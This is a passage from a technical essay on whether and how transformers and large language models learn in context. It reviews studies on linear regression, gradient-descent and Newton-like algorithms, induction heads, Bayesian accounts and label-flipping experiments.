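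Formal and empirical results also differ for language models. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning. But in large-scale experiments that controlled for memorisation, changes in the data and the wording of prompts, de Wynter found only a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks, and accuracy varied between formally similar tasks. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

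De Wynter also raises a more basic objection, that in-context learning does not explicitly encode what the model observes. I find this less persuasive than the evidence of poor performance on new tasks. *Learning without training* shows an equivalence between context and a weight change, and it would be odd to count the weight change as learning but not the effect of the context, only because the result is in a different place.

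### A matter of degree

By the end of the 2020 debate, several participants had stopped looking for a sharp line. One compared the distinction to that between warm and hot water, rather than water and ice. In Demski's weather example, if rain always comes in pairs of days, a forecaster that sees one rainy day and predicts another has only used a stored fact. If rain instead becomes more likely the longer it has rained, the frozen forecaster does better on rainy spells as it sees more rainy days. The pattern itself could also drift, so that sun and rain alternate for a while, then long spells become more likely to end, then rain-rain-sun repeats. A forecaster that copes with all of this begins to look like a general-purpose learner, though no single step turned it into one. Demski guessed that at some level of complexity, general adaptation becomes easier to learn than all the particular patterns,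 but he offered no experiment to show where that level lies.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, turned a similar view into a definition. For them, a task calls for in-context learning whenever the best policy with access to the history beats the best policy without it:

E[L(π\*(o₁, …, oₜ))] < E[L(π\*(oₜ, t))]

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, π\* is the best policy given the information in brackets, L is the loss, and E averages over the task distribution. The policy on the right receives the step number t so that reciting one fixed sequence doesn't qualify as in-context learning. Pong does qualify if the network receives one frame at a time, because a single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction. Shah's comparison of playing a bandit to playing Pong still holds, but playing Pong itself involves a very small amount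 of in-context learning.

The simplest case that Lampinen and colleagues describe is a memory task, in which a network sees a list of numbers and must reproduce it after a delay. A trained network can do this with lists that never occurred in training. Interpreting ordinary language requires a little more. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Learning from word pairs is more complex. In a still more complex case, language models given several related tasks in one prompt learn the later ones faster than the earlier ones, which is learning to learn within a single context.

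Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad definition may seem to make the term meaningless. But they think most people would say a model is learning when it reads a truly new definition and uses it to answer questions correctly. They argue that this differs only slightly from a model reading about an unknown person and working out whom a later "she" refers to. A participant in the LessWrong debate, who wanted to keep the word "learning" for lasting change, had likewise accepted that a model given new mathematical definitions and asked for new proofs would have to learn in the everyday sense.

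Each small step is plausible, but a chain of them can connect very different things, just as small rises in temperature connect cold water to boiling water. In practice, the two ends of the chain differ in how well they generalise, and a model can meet the definition without generalising much. Even a model that only counts short runs of words adapts to context in a basic way. Lampinen and colleagues therefore propose examining whether a model can learn really new tasks, whether it can learn the same task from examples, instructions or explanations, and how flexibly it can use what it learns.

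The last of these gets the least attention. A person who has worked out the rule 2x + 1 from whole-number examples can apply it to fractions, explain it in words or write it as a line of code. Lampinen and colleagues show a language model doing something comparable in simple cases. It learned a function from examples and then used it in ways the examples did not suggest. The coin forecaster cannot do this, because its two counts are useful only for forecasting the next flip.

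## Which algorithms do small trained networks run?

Transformers trained on many line-fitting problems give almost the same answers as a least-squares program. Researchers generate these problems themselves, so they know the best possible answers and can compare the transformers with known methods in detail.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights only on linear functions of 20 numbers. Such a function, written w·x, multiplies each number in the input x by its own coefficient in w and adds up the results. Each training sequence used new random coefficients. The network read inputs and answers in turn, and predicted each answer before reading it. Training covered 32 million functions.

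The researchers then tested the frozen network on new functions, scaling the error so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. Twenty exact examples are enough to determine twenty coefficients, so least squares reaches an error of 0 at that point. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorised functions can't explain this. Garg and colleagues calculated that the best match among all 32 million training functions would leave an error of about 0.2. A network that saw only 10,000 functions in training did about as well as the original, although the best match among those would leave an error of 0.5. So the network can learn functions it has never stored, unlike the program that knew only three coins.

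The network doesn't just look up the nearest example either. In one test, the researchers fixed the sign of each input across all the examples, so the query usually lay in a different region from every one of them. The error with 40 examples was still only 0.004. In another test, they added noise to the answers, though the network had been trained without noise. With noisy examples, the error of least squares rises when the number of examples is close to the number of coefficients, then falls again. The network's error rose and fell in the same way. This is better evidence of a shared method than matching right answers would be, since many methods give the right answer.

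But the network no longer matched least squares when all the inputs were multiplied by three. Its error with 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, whereas this scaling makes no difference to least squares. Whatever procedure the network had learned was tuned to the range of its training inputs.

Garg and colleagues also trained separate networks on three harder classes of functions, all with 20 inputs:

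| Functions | Examples | Network's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, only 3 inputs matter | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees, 4 levels deep | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training such a network on the examples) |

Lasso is a version of least squares that favours functions with few nonzero coefficients, and XGBoost is a widely used program for learning trees. The comparison on trees slightly favours the network, because these trees depend only on whether each input is positive or negative, which the network could learn in training. When XGBoost received only the signs, its error fell to 0.31. The network's error was still much lower, at 0.12, even though nobody had programmed a tree-learning method into it.

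### Represent, find, use

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes training on many prompts as a way of learning a learning algorithm. The network's answers alone don't identify which algorithm it learned, because different algorithms can reach the same least-squares answer. One might solve all the equations at once, another might update a solution one example at a time, and a third might take many small steps of gradient descent.

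Three claims about transformers and algorithms are easy to confuse. The first is that a transformer can represent an algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out. The second is that training finds such a setting. The third is that the trained network uses the algorithm to make its predictions. Writing down suitable weights is enough to prove the first claim, but the other two need experiments on trained networks.

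### One layer, one gradient step

The evidence for all three is strongest for a very small network. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax and multiplies the stored values directly by the raw scores.

To see what this has to do with gradient descent, take a learner that predicts w·x and measures its squared error on N examples:

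L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

A gradient step of size η adds −(η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ to w. If w starts at zero, every prediction is zero and the new w is simply (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

w·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

The attention layer computes the same thing if the keys are the example inputs xᵢ, the values are their answers yᵢ, the query is x, and the output is scaled by η/N. The layer then makes the prediction that one gradient step would give, without explicitly computing w.

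Suppose the prompt contains two examples, (1, 0) with the answer 2 and (0, 1) with the answer −1, and the query is (1, 1). Both products xᵢ·x equal 1, so the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and dividing by N = 2 gives a prediction of η/2. With a step size of 1, the layer predicts 0.5. With a step size of 2, it predicts 1, which is correct because the examples come from the function 2x₁ − x₂.

One step is enough here only because the two inputs don't overlap (their product is zero). Suppose the second example is instead (1, 1), whose answer under the same function is 1, and the query is (0, 1), whose answer is −1. The sum is 2×0 + 1×1 = 1, so the prediction is again η/2, which is positive for every step size, although the right answer is negative. Gradient descent needs more steps to separate the two inputs' contributions to the second answer. With a step size of 1, it takes 24 steps to get within 0.01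 of −1.

More layers can perform more steps. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the first layer also subtracts from each example's answer the part that its step already explains, and the next layer fits what is left.

To find out what training produces, the researchers trained single linear layers on random linear functions with ten inputs and ten examples. The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best possible step size. After a correction for an arbitrary scaling factor, its weights closely matched the ones the researchers had written down, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that worked equally well. When the researchers moved the inputs outside the training range, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, scaling its updates by 0.75. The loss kept falling for 50 rounds,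 as it did for gradient descent, although the layer had been trained for only one round.

So this layer almost certainly does take a gradient step, but it is less clear that this tells us much about which algorithms training favors. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear attention can do no better than this, so the result doesn't show that training would still produce gradient descent in a network capable of a better method.

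The set-up also simplified the task in two ways. First, each item in the sequence contained both an input and its answer. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and answers in separate items, as in an ordinary prompt, the network needed two layers to match one gradient step, and training took about ten times as long. The first layer copied each answer next to its input, which the network learned to do only when that layer used softmax. Second, the layer that does the learning had no softmax. A single layer with softmax did not match gradient descent. Softmax shares are positive and add up to one, so they can't directly reproduce scores like xᵢ·x, though two softmax heads (attention operations running side by side) can come close if one head's output is subtracted from the other's.

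### What deeper networks do instead

With more layers, the trained networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues described the difference as a small addition to gradient descent, and called the result GD++. Before each step, GD++ shrinks the inputs along the directions that many of them share, which makes overlapping examples easier to tell apart. With one extra number, it almost perfectly matched a network that applied one layer twice. With ten, it closely matched the predictions of a five-layer network, but averaging that network's weights with the constructed ones now increased the loss. The evidence at five layers therefore rests more on behaviour than on the weights.

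Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found that the algorithm that best described a network's behaviour depended on the network's size. They used complete transformers and functions of eight inputs. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares itself. When there were too few examples to determine the function, these networks produced the fitting function with the smallest coefficients, as the standard version of least squares does.

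In the ridge phase, a shallow network could be running an unfinished least-squares calculation rather than a separate algorithm. Iterative methods that stop early usually leave the coefficients too small, much as a ridge penalty would.

When the answers are noisy, the best method is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. Suppose both variances are 1, there is one input, and the only example is x = 1 with the answer 2. Least squares estimates the coefficient as 2. The Bayes-optimal estimate is 1, because the noise and the coefficient have equal variance and so are each expected to account for half of the answer. At every noise level that Akyürek and colleagues tried, the Bayes-optimal penalty best described their large network's predictions. Mikulik and colleagues had found the same result for LSTMs on coin and bandit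 problems, but here the optimal solution takes some linear algebra.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for the algorithm's intermediate results. They trained probes, small extra networks that predict a given quantity from the activations, to recover Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and the final coefficients. For a single input, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is the sum of products (76 in the earlier line-fitting example). The probes could recover the sum from around layer 7 and the coefficients from around layer 12, the same order in which a least-squares program would compute them. As a check, the researchers trained a network on a single function, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes on that network were significantly worse at recovering the sums.

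This is suggestive, but as with the untrained LSTMs, the network may not use a quantity to make its predictions just because the quantity can be read from it. Akyürek and colleagues read the quantities but did not overwrite them to see whether the predictions changed, and describe this part of their evidence as preliminary.

### Faster than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that gradient descent is the wrong comparison for deep networks. They trained a 12-layer transformer as Garg and colleagues had, froze it, and fitted a new output stage to each layer. They could then compare the best prediction available at each layer with the successive steps of known methods.

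The method that fitted well was a version of Newton's method. Least squares has to undo the overlap between inputs, which means inverting a matrix S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ that records how the inputs overlap. Newton's method starts with a rough guess M at the inverse and improves it using only multiplication and subtraction:

M ← 2M − MSM

With one input, S is a number and M should be 1/S. If S×M differs from 1 by e, it differs by e² after the update. An error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error by the same factor at every step. In the example with overlapping inputs, if both methods start from the same first gradient step, k rounds of Newton's method get exactly as far as 2ᵏ gradient steps. Five rounds therefore match 32 gradient steps, more than the 24 needed to get within 0.01.

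In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, each middle layer improved the prediction about as much as three rounds of Newton's method. Some single layers improved it as much as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. The researchers then made the problem harder by stretching the inputs along half of the directions. Gradient descent now needed 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 rounds of Newton's method.

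I think this rules out plain gradient descent, one step per layer, for these networks. It does not show that they run Newton's method, because another fast method called BFGS fitted about equally well. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Their proof also supports this weaker claim. It constructs weights that carry out k rounds of Newton's method in k + 8 layers, or 29 layers for 21 rounds. The trained network needed only 12 layers to get as far, so it must be doing something more compact than the construction. They also mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), in which a variant of gradient descent converges as fast as Newton's method. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call the algorithm.

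The architecture matters too. An LSTM trained on the same data had much larger errors, and its predictions did not improve from layer to layer. It fitted recent examples better than early ones, like a learner that takes one gradient step on each example in turn. Fu and colleagues suggest that its limited memory forces it to learn this way, whereas a transformer can go back to every example at every layer.

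### Learning from next-item prediction

All these networks trained on sequences laid out as problems with answers, but text isn't laid out that way. The 2023 follow-up by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, dropped this helpful layout. In the simplest version, each sequence was a series of vectors, each produced by multiplying the previous one by a hidden matrix that changed from one sequence to the next. The transformer only had to predict the next vector, so every vector was both the answer to the one before it and the question for the one after it.

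The first layer learned to attach each item to the one before, which turned the sequence into a list of input-target pairs. The later layers behaved as if they were fitting a linear model to these pairs. As the sequence got longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell in almost the same way as that of a seven-step algorithm the researchers had derived, which combines gradient descent with a correction for overlapping inputs. They had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to resemble the network, which makes the match more convincing. They call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer because it reduces an error measure of its own on the sequence so far, which is just the squared error in predicting the next vector.

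One result is hard to explain without the proposed mechanism. The trained transformer was tested on ordinary regression, a task that played no part in its training, with inputs and answers alternating in the sequence. It learned from the examples, but less well than it should have, and its error rose at first. The first layer was joining every item to the next, even when the two were not an input and its answer. Given 3, 7, 5, 11, such a learner would pick up the correct pairs "3 gives 7" and "5 gives 11", but also "7 gives 5". Least squares applied to all of these pairs also gets worse before it gets better.

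### Induction heads

Fitting a line makes sense for numbers, but it would be no help in guessing which surname follows "Mrs". For that, a network can look up what followed "Mrs" last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit that does this. It needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far contains "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached another "Mrs":

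1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the new "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for positions that carry the information "Mrs came before". It finds "Dursley". This second head is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies what it found towards the output, which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

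The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as an attention head that does this matching and copying on repeated strings of random tokens. The rule is a simple learning algorithm in the sense used so far, because a longer text provides more examples to look up. It also leads to mistakes when a familiar token is followed by something new. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting that first "Potter" at the point in training when induction heads formed.

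The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in log loss. An advantage of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit, showed neither the jump nor induction heads.

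Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix in information from the previous token, which is otherwise the first head's role. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also switched off heads one at a time in small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. This is evidence that the models use induction heads as well as contain them, and it is more direct than any evidence from the regression studies.

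The researchers had no such experiments for large models. But in a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copied random strings and also performed more abstract tasks. One head handled made-up labels for combinations such as "month, animal" and "colour, fruit", and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines from the correct category. So the circuit may match on meaning as well as on exact tokens. But the researchers point out that the jump in training could instead be the moment when models learn to combine layers in general, and induction heads could be only one result of that.

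Induction heads and the line-fitting networks both begin by attaching each item to its predecessor. Suppose the examples are (1, 0) with the answer 2 and (0, 1) with the answer −1, and the query is (2, 0). A copying head returns 2, the answer to the better-matching example, while a gradient step of size 2 returns 4, which is correct. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that copying from similar examples gets worse as the vectors get longer, while least squares is hardly affected. On their tasks, the later layers worked almost as well when the researchers replaced softmax attention with linear attention, which is evidence against a sharp lookup. Networks can learn either algorithm, and which one they learn seems to depend on which works better on their training data.

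### Mechanistic work since 2025

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examines how the copying circuit forms during training, using a minimal task and a simplified transformer. The researchers proved that training moves the weights within a space of 19 dimensions, however many weights there are, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the circuit's appearance. The time the circuit takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time. These results are for a network much simpler than a language model.

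*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) proposes another algorithm, belief propagation, which combines uncertain evidence by passing messages between linked variables. The paper gives weights that would carry it out and reports that trained models learn it too. It also predicts particular patterns in the weights of any transformer that uses belief propagation to reason over structured knowledge. These predictions are testable, but until someone checks them in ordinary language models, the evidence is strongest that transformers can represent the algorithm.

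The evidence on copying in larger models has also grown. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that induction heads appear consistently across models and scales. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two small language models fell to chance on an artificial sequence task without these heads. However, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers.

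## Do large language models learn in the same way?

The regression networks trained only on problems with answers. A language model trains on books, web pages and code, which already cover many of the tasks that users put in prompts. If it answers well after a few examples, it may have learned a rule from them, or the examples may only have indicated which familiar task to do.

Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, as a meta-learner, and compared the way it adapts to the way the bandit-playing RL² networks do. They typically gave it 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The examples probably showed the model what an answer should look like, since they were about other questions and can hardly have taught it the answers.

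Another test asked models to remove stray symbols from a word, and larger models gained more from each extra example. Ordinary text contains little of this task, so the improvement looks more like learning. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning a skill from scratch, and thought GPT-3's place on it might vary from task to task. They suggested that unscrambling words and defining nonsense words were the most likely cases of new learning, and said that the ability to translate must come from training.

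### Recognising a concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) put the recognition view into mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as a short biography's usual order of name, nationality and occupation. A network has to infer the concept to predict the document well. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the same inference leads it to complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". This is the Bayes-optimal prediction from the coin example, with concepts in place of coins. As examples accumulate, nearly all the probability moves to one concept.

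Prompts join examples in ways that ordinary text does not. A biography does not normally go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these joins can mislead the inference. Suppose each example is twice as likely under the right concept as under a rival. Ignoring the joins, ten examples favour the right concept by 1,024 to 1. If each join favours the rival by a factor of 1.5, the odds fall to about 18 to 1, and if the factor is 3, the rival becomes more likely. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins.

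To test the idea, they trained small transformers and LSTMs on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When all the training text came from one concept, extra examples made no difference. Like the program limited to three coins, the networks also failed on prompts generated from concepts that were absent from training.

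This test shows that recognition alone can produce the usual improvement with more examples. It is weaker evidence about GPT-3, whose training text contains far more than five concepts. The regression network that Garg and colleagues trained on 10,000 functions did learn functions it had never seen.

### Random labels

A prompt might contain sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. If the model learns from how the reviews and labels are paired, random labels should ruin its performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this with six language models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores were only 0 to 5 percentage points lower with random labels than with correct ones, and still higher than with no examples.

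Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, which is the usual method. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, the models performed about as poorly as with no examples, or worse. Adding more than eight examples raised scores little, whether the labels were right or random.

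One of the six models, MetaICL, had received extra training on many datasets laid out as prompts with examples, yet it used the pairing of inputs and labels less than the others did. Random labels lowered its score by less than one point. Min and colleagues suspect that this training encourages a model to rely on whatever is easiest to exploit, such as the format. If the format and the label names are enough to identify the task, training does little to make the network use the pairs.

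But random labels are a limited test. They remove the evidence for the usual rule without offering another, so even a good learner would have nothing to learn from them and would sensibly fall back on the ordinary meaning of "positive". The experiment shows that these models could manage without the pairing on tasks they could already do, not that they were unable to use it. The averages also obscure some large effects. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases.

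Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, but that they did if learning includes adapting to the format and the kind of text.

### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

A prompt can only test whether a model learns a new pairing if it contains one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, marking favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", so that the examples contradicted what the model had learned in training. Small models kept to the usual meanings, while large models could follow the examples instead.

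They also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Because these words don't indicate which reviews belong together, a model can beat chance only by using the pairs. This ability also appeared mainly in larger models.

Even so, a model can succeed with "foo" and "bar" without learning much. If it already separates favourable from unfavourable reviews, it only has to learn from the examples which word goes with which group, and that is one bit of information. Another result from the same study is harder to explain this way. Large enough models could perform linear classification with arbitrary labels, which means finding a boundary between groups of numbers. A model cannot find that boundary by recognising a familiar category. Of these tests, this one is closest to the regression experiments, though success at it does not show which algorithm the model uses.

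Wei and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow written requests. Instruction tuning made the models better at using new pairings, but it strengthened their reliance on usual meanings even more.

More examples did not remove that reliance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with as many examples as the set-up allowed, and the models still usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. A conventional classifier trained from scratch would do equally well with either, because it treats labels as arbitrary symbols.

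All these experiments used models released by 2023, so they don't describe current systems. The difference between large and small models is a reason not to assume the old results apply to newer models.

### Can the Bayesian account absorb both results?

A Bayesian learner can also switch to new labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that the results with flipped and meaningless labels are consistent with Bayesian learning. It uses Dirichlet distributions, which extend the coin-counting rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), from two outcomes to many. The prior in that rule counts as two imaginary flips. If training counts as ten imaginary examples of the usual labelling, then after sixteen flipped examples the learner gives the flipped label a probability of 16/26, or 62%. If training counts as thirty, the probability is 16/46, or 35%, and the learner keeps to the usual label.

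But a Bayesian explanation can fit either result, depending on how strong a prior one chooses. Larger models may well have stronger expectations about what "positive" means, yet they were the ones that followed the flipped labels. To explain this, a Bayesian has to assume that larger models also give more weight to the possibility that a prompt redefines its words. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

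A stricter test checks for the martingale property. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. After three heads, the coin learner forecasts 4/5. Another head would raise that to 5/6, and a tail would lower it to 4/6. Weighted by their probabilities, 4/5 and 1/5, these forecasts average 4/5. *AutoElicit* (2024), which studies language models as a source of expert judgement, reports that other researchers found language models violating this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. That rules out exact Bayesian updating in the cases tested, but a model could still recognise tasks by a rougher method.

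### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Experiments on activations can show what a model extracts from its examples. Hendel and colleagues copied a single task vector into a prompt without examples. That vector cannot contain a whole dictionary or a list of every fruit's colour, so this knowledge must already be in the weights. For tasks that need such knowledge, the examples mostly seem to select something the model can already do.

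The selection can be more complicated than a simple switch. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also restored tasks by moving activations into prompts that had neither instructions nor examples. But it found that a model represents a task differently when solving it alone than when solving it as part of a larger context, and that the representations also depend on the task's complexity.

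Function vectors are closely related to task vectors. To make one, researchers average each selected attention head's output over many prompts for a task, then sum the averages. Adding this vector to a model's activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads, which copy what followed a similar token earlier. They switched off each kind in 12 language models. Accuracy on prompts with examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

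This is compatible with the earlier finding that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts later tokens in ordinary text, whereas Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training. Copying may therefore be a step toward a more abstract mechanism, though this is still a conjecture.

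### Context as a small change of weights

Dherin and colleagues' *Learning without training* (2025), which shows that examples can have the same effect as an adjustment to the weights, seems to favour the view that models learn. The core of the result is short enough to check. Suppose attention passes a vector a to the next layer when the prompt contains only the query, and a + d when it also contains examples. The next layer multiplies what it receives by a weight matrix W. Then

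W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ/|a|²) a

because aᵀa = |a|². The layer would therefore give the same output without the examples if one added W d aᵀ/|a|² to its weights. The added matrix is small in the sense that two vectors determine all its entries.

The identity holds for any d, including one produced by irrelevant text, so it does not show that the adjustment improves anything. Both a and d also depend on the query, so a new query generally needs a new adjustment. Fine-tuning (further training of the weights on chosen examples) instead produces one set of weights that is used for all queries. The result correctly describes what context does to a layer, but it does not show whether the model has learned a rule or, if it has, by what algorithm.

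### The case against gradient descent

Small linear-attention networks take gradient steps on their examples. Some researchers proposed that language models do the same, and that in-context learning is a hidden form of fine-tuning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the evidence did not support this claim. The earlier studies showed that weights that implement gradient descent exist, or that training on regression problems finds them, but not that training on ordinary text finds them.

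Their most general argument concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages the gradients of all the examples, so their order does not matter. A language model reads the examples from left to right, and its answers depend on their order. Shen and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model eight labelled news items in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied far more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time, for which order does matter.

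The team also fine-tuned LLaMA on one to eight examples and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those of the original model reading the same examples in a prompt. These lists overlapped much less than the lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also less accurate on most datasets. On the news items, it reached 42% with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

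A defender of the gradient-descent account could reply that Shen and colleagues define equivalence as identical output for every set of examples and every query, a standard no trained network is likely to meet. Even the regression transformers, which come close to least squares, probably don't give exactly the same answer for every order of the examples, as least squares does. Sensitivity to order is also a problem for the rival Bayesian theory, since an ideal Bayesian who treats the examples as independent would ignore their order. The accuracy of the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained to illustrate Bayesian inference varied by 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the order of the same four examples.

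Shen and colleagues also compared the likely tokens of fine-tuned models that differed only in learning rate and length of training. Most of these pairs had little overlap too. Since two runs of gradient descent can differ this much, low overlap between in-context learning and fine-tuning is weak evidence that in-context learning doesn't involve gradient descent.

Another argument against LLaMA using the construction by von Oswald and colleagues is that its key and query matrices are not nearly sparse enough. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's matrices would be zero. But this difference doesn't rule out a rotated version of the construction, because sparsity depends on the coordinates. If one rotates the space in which a network represents its inputs and adjusts the matrices to match, a matrix of mostly zeros can become one with few zeros while the network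 computes the same thing.

Finally, the account may apply to a small model inside the network rather than to all its weights. Shen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning only the value weights of one middle or one late layer. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network, and that a claim limited to certain tasks might still hold.

These replies leave the hypothesis possible but don't provide evidence for it. The order results count against the simple version, in which a prompt works like ordinary fine-tuning. To make a narrower version convincing, someone would have to find the fitted quantities inside a text-trained model, change them, and show that its answers change as predicted, as with the sums in the line-fitting example.

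### Tasks made of familiar parts

Recognition and learning are easier to tell apart if a task is indivisible. Under Bayes' rule, a task with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the examples show. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026) accepts this but points out that a model need not select the whole task at once. It may be able to carry out an unfamiliar task as a series of familiar ones, each applied to the result of the last.

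The earlier addition task, in which every answer is one too high, is a simple example. The training data for Llama-3 and Phi-4 may never have included this task, but it did include addition and adding one. A model with 1,000 basic skills can chain three of them in a billion ways, and about 30 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one chain. On this view, a system that only recognises which skills a task needs can behave much like one that learns the whole task, as long as it already has those skills.

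For sorting reviews, translating or naming capitals, examples mostly help the model recognize a task it already knows. Arbitrary labels also require some learning, usually just matching the labels to categories the model already has. For new rules built from familiar operations, the model may be combining those operations, at least when the rule is short. A learning algorithm like those in the small networks is most plausible for numerical problems such as linear classification, but the results on text-trained models do not identify a specific algorithm, such as gradient descent or least squares.

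In early 2026, large language models' success with short lists of examples did not carry over to tasks that depend on a large body of new information. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, puts the new knowledge needed for each task into the prompt. In February 2026, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models have since overtaken all ten.

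Part of the difficulty may lie in using what the model has picked up. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences produced by a random walk through a hidden arrangement of states, such as a line. The leading models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of them predicted the next item reasonably well, which requires some grasp of which states are neighbours. A second task required models to apply the arrangement to a new problem. Open-weight models did poorly, even when the prompt included examples of successful solutions. Many of the leading models did markedly better, especially when the states lay along a line, but none solved the task completely.

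## When does training favour learning over memorising?

It is hard to tell whether a language model has learned a task from its prompt or is recalling it from training, because nobody can list the tasks in its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the tasks themselves. They can then train one network on a hundred tasks and another on a million, and test both on a task that was in neither training set.

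Kirsch and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, each labelled 0 to 9. To make a task, they multiplied the pixels of every image by a random matrix A and shuffled the ten labels with a random permutation ρ:
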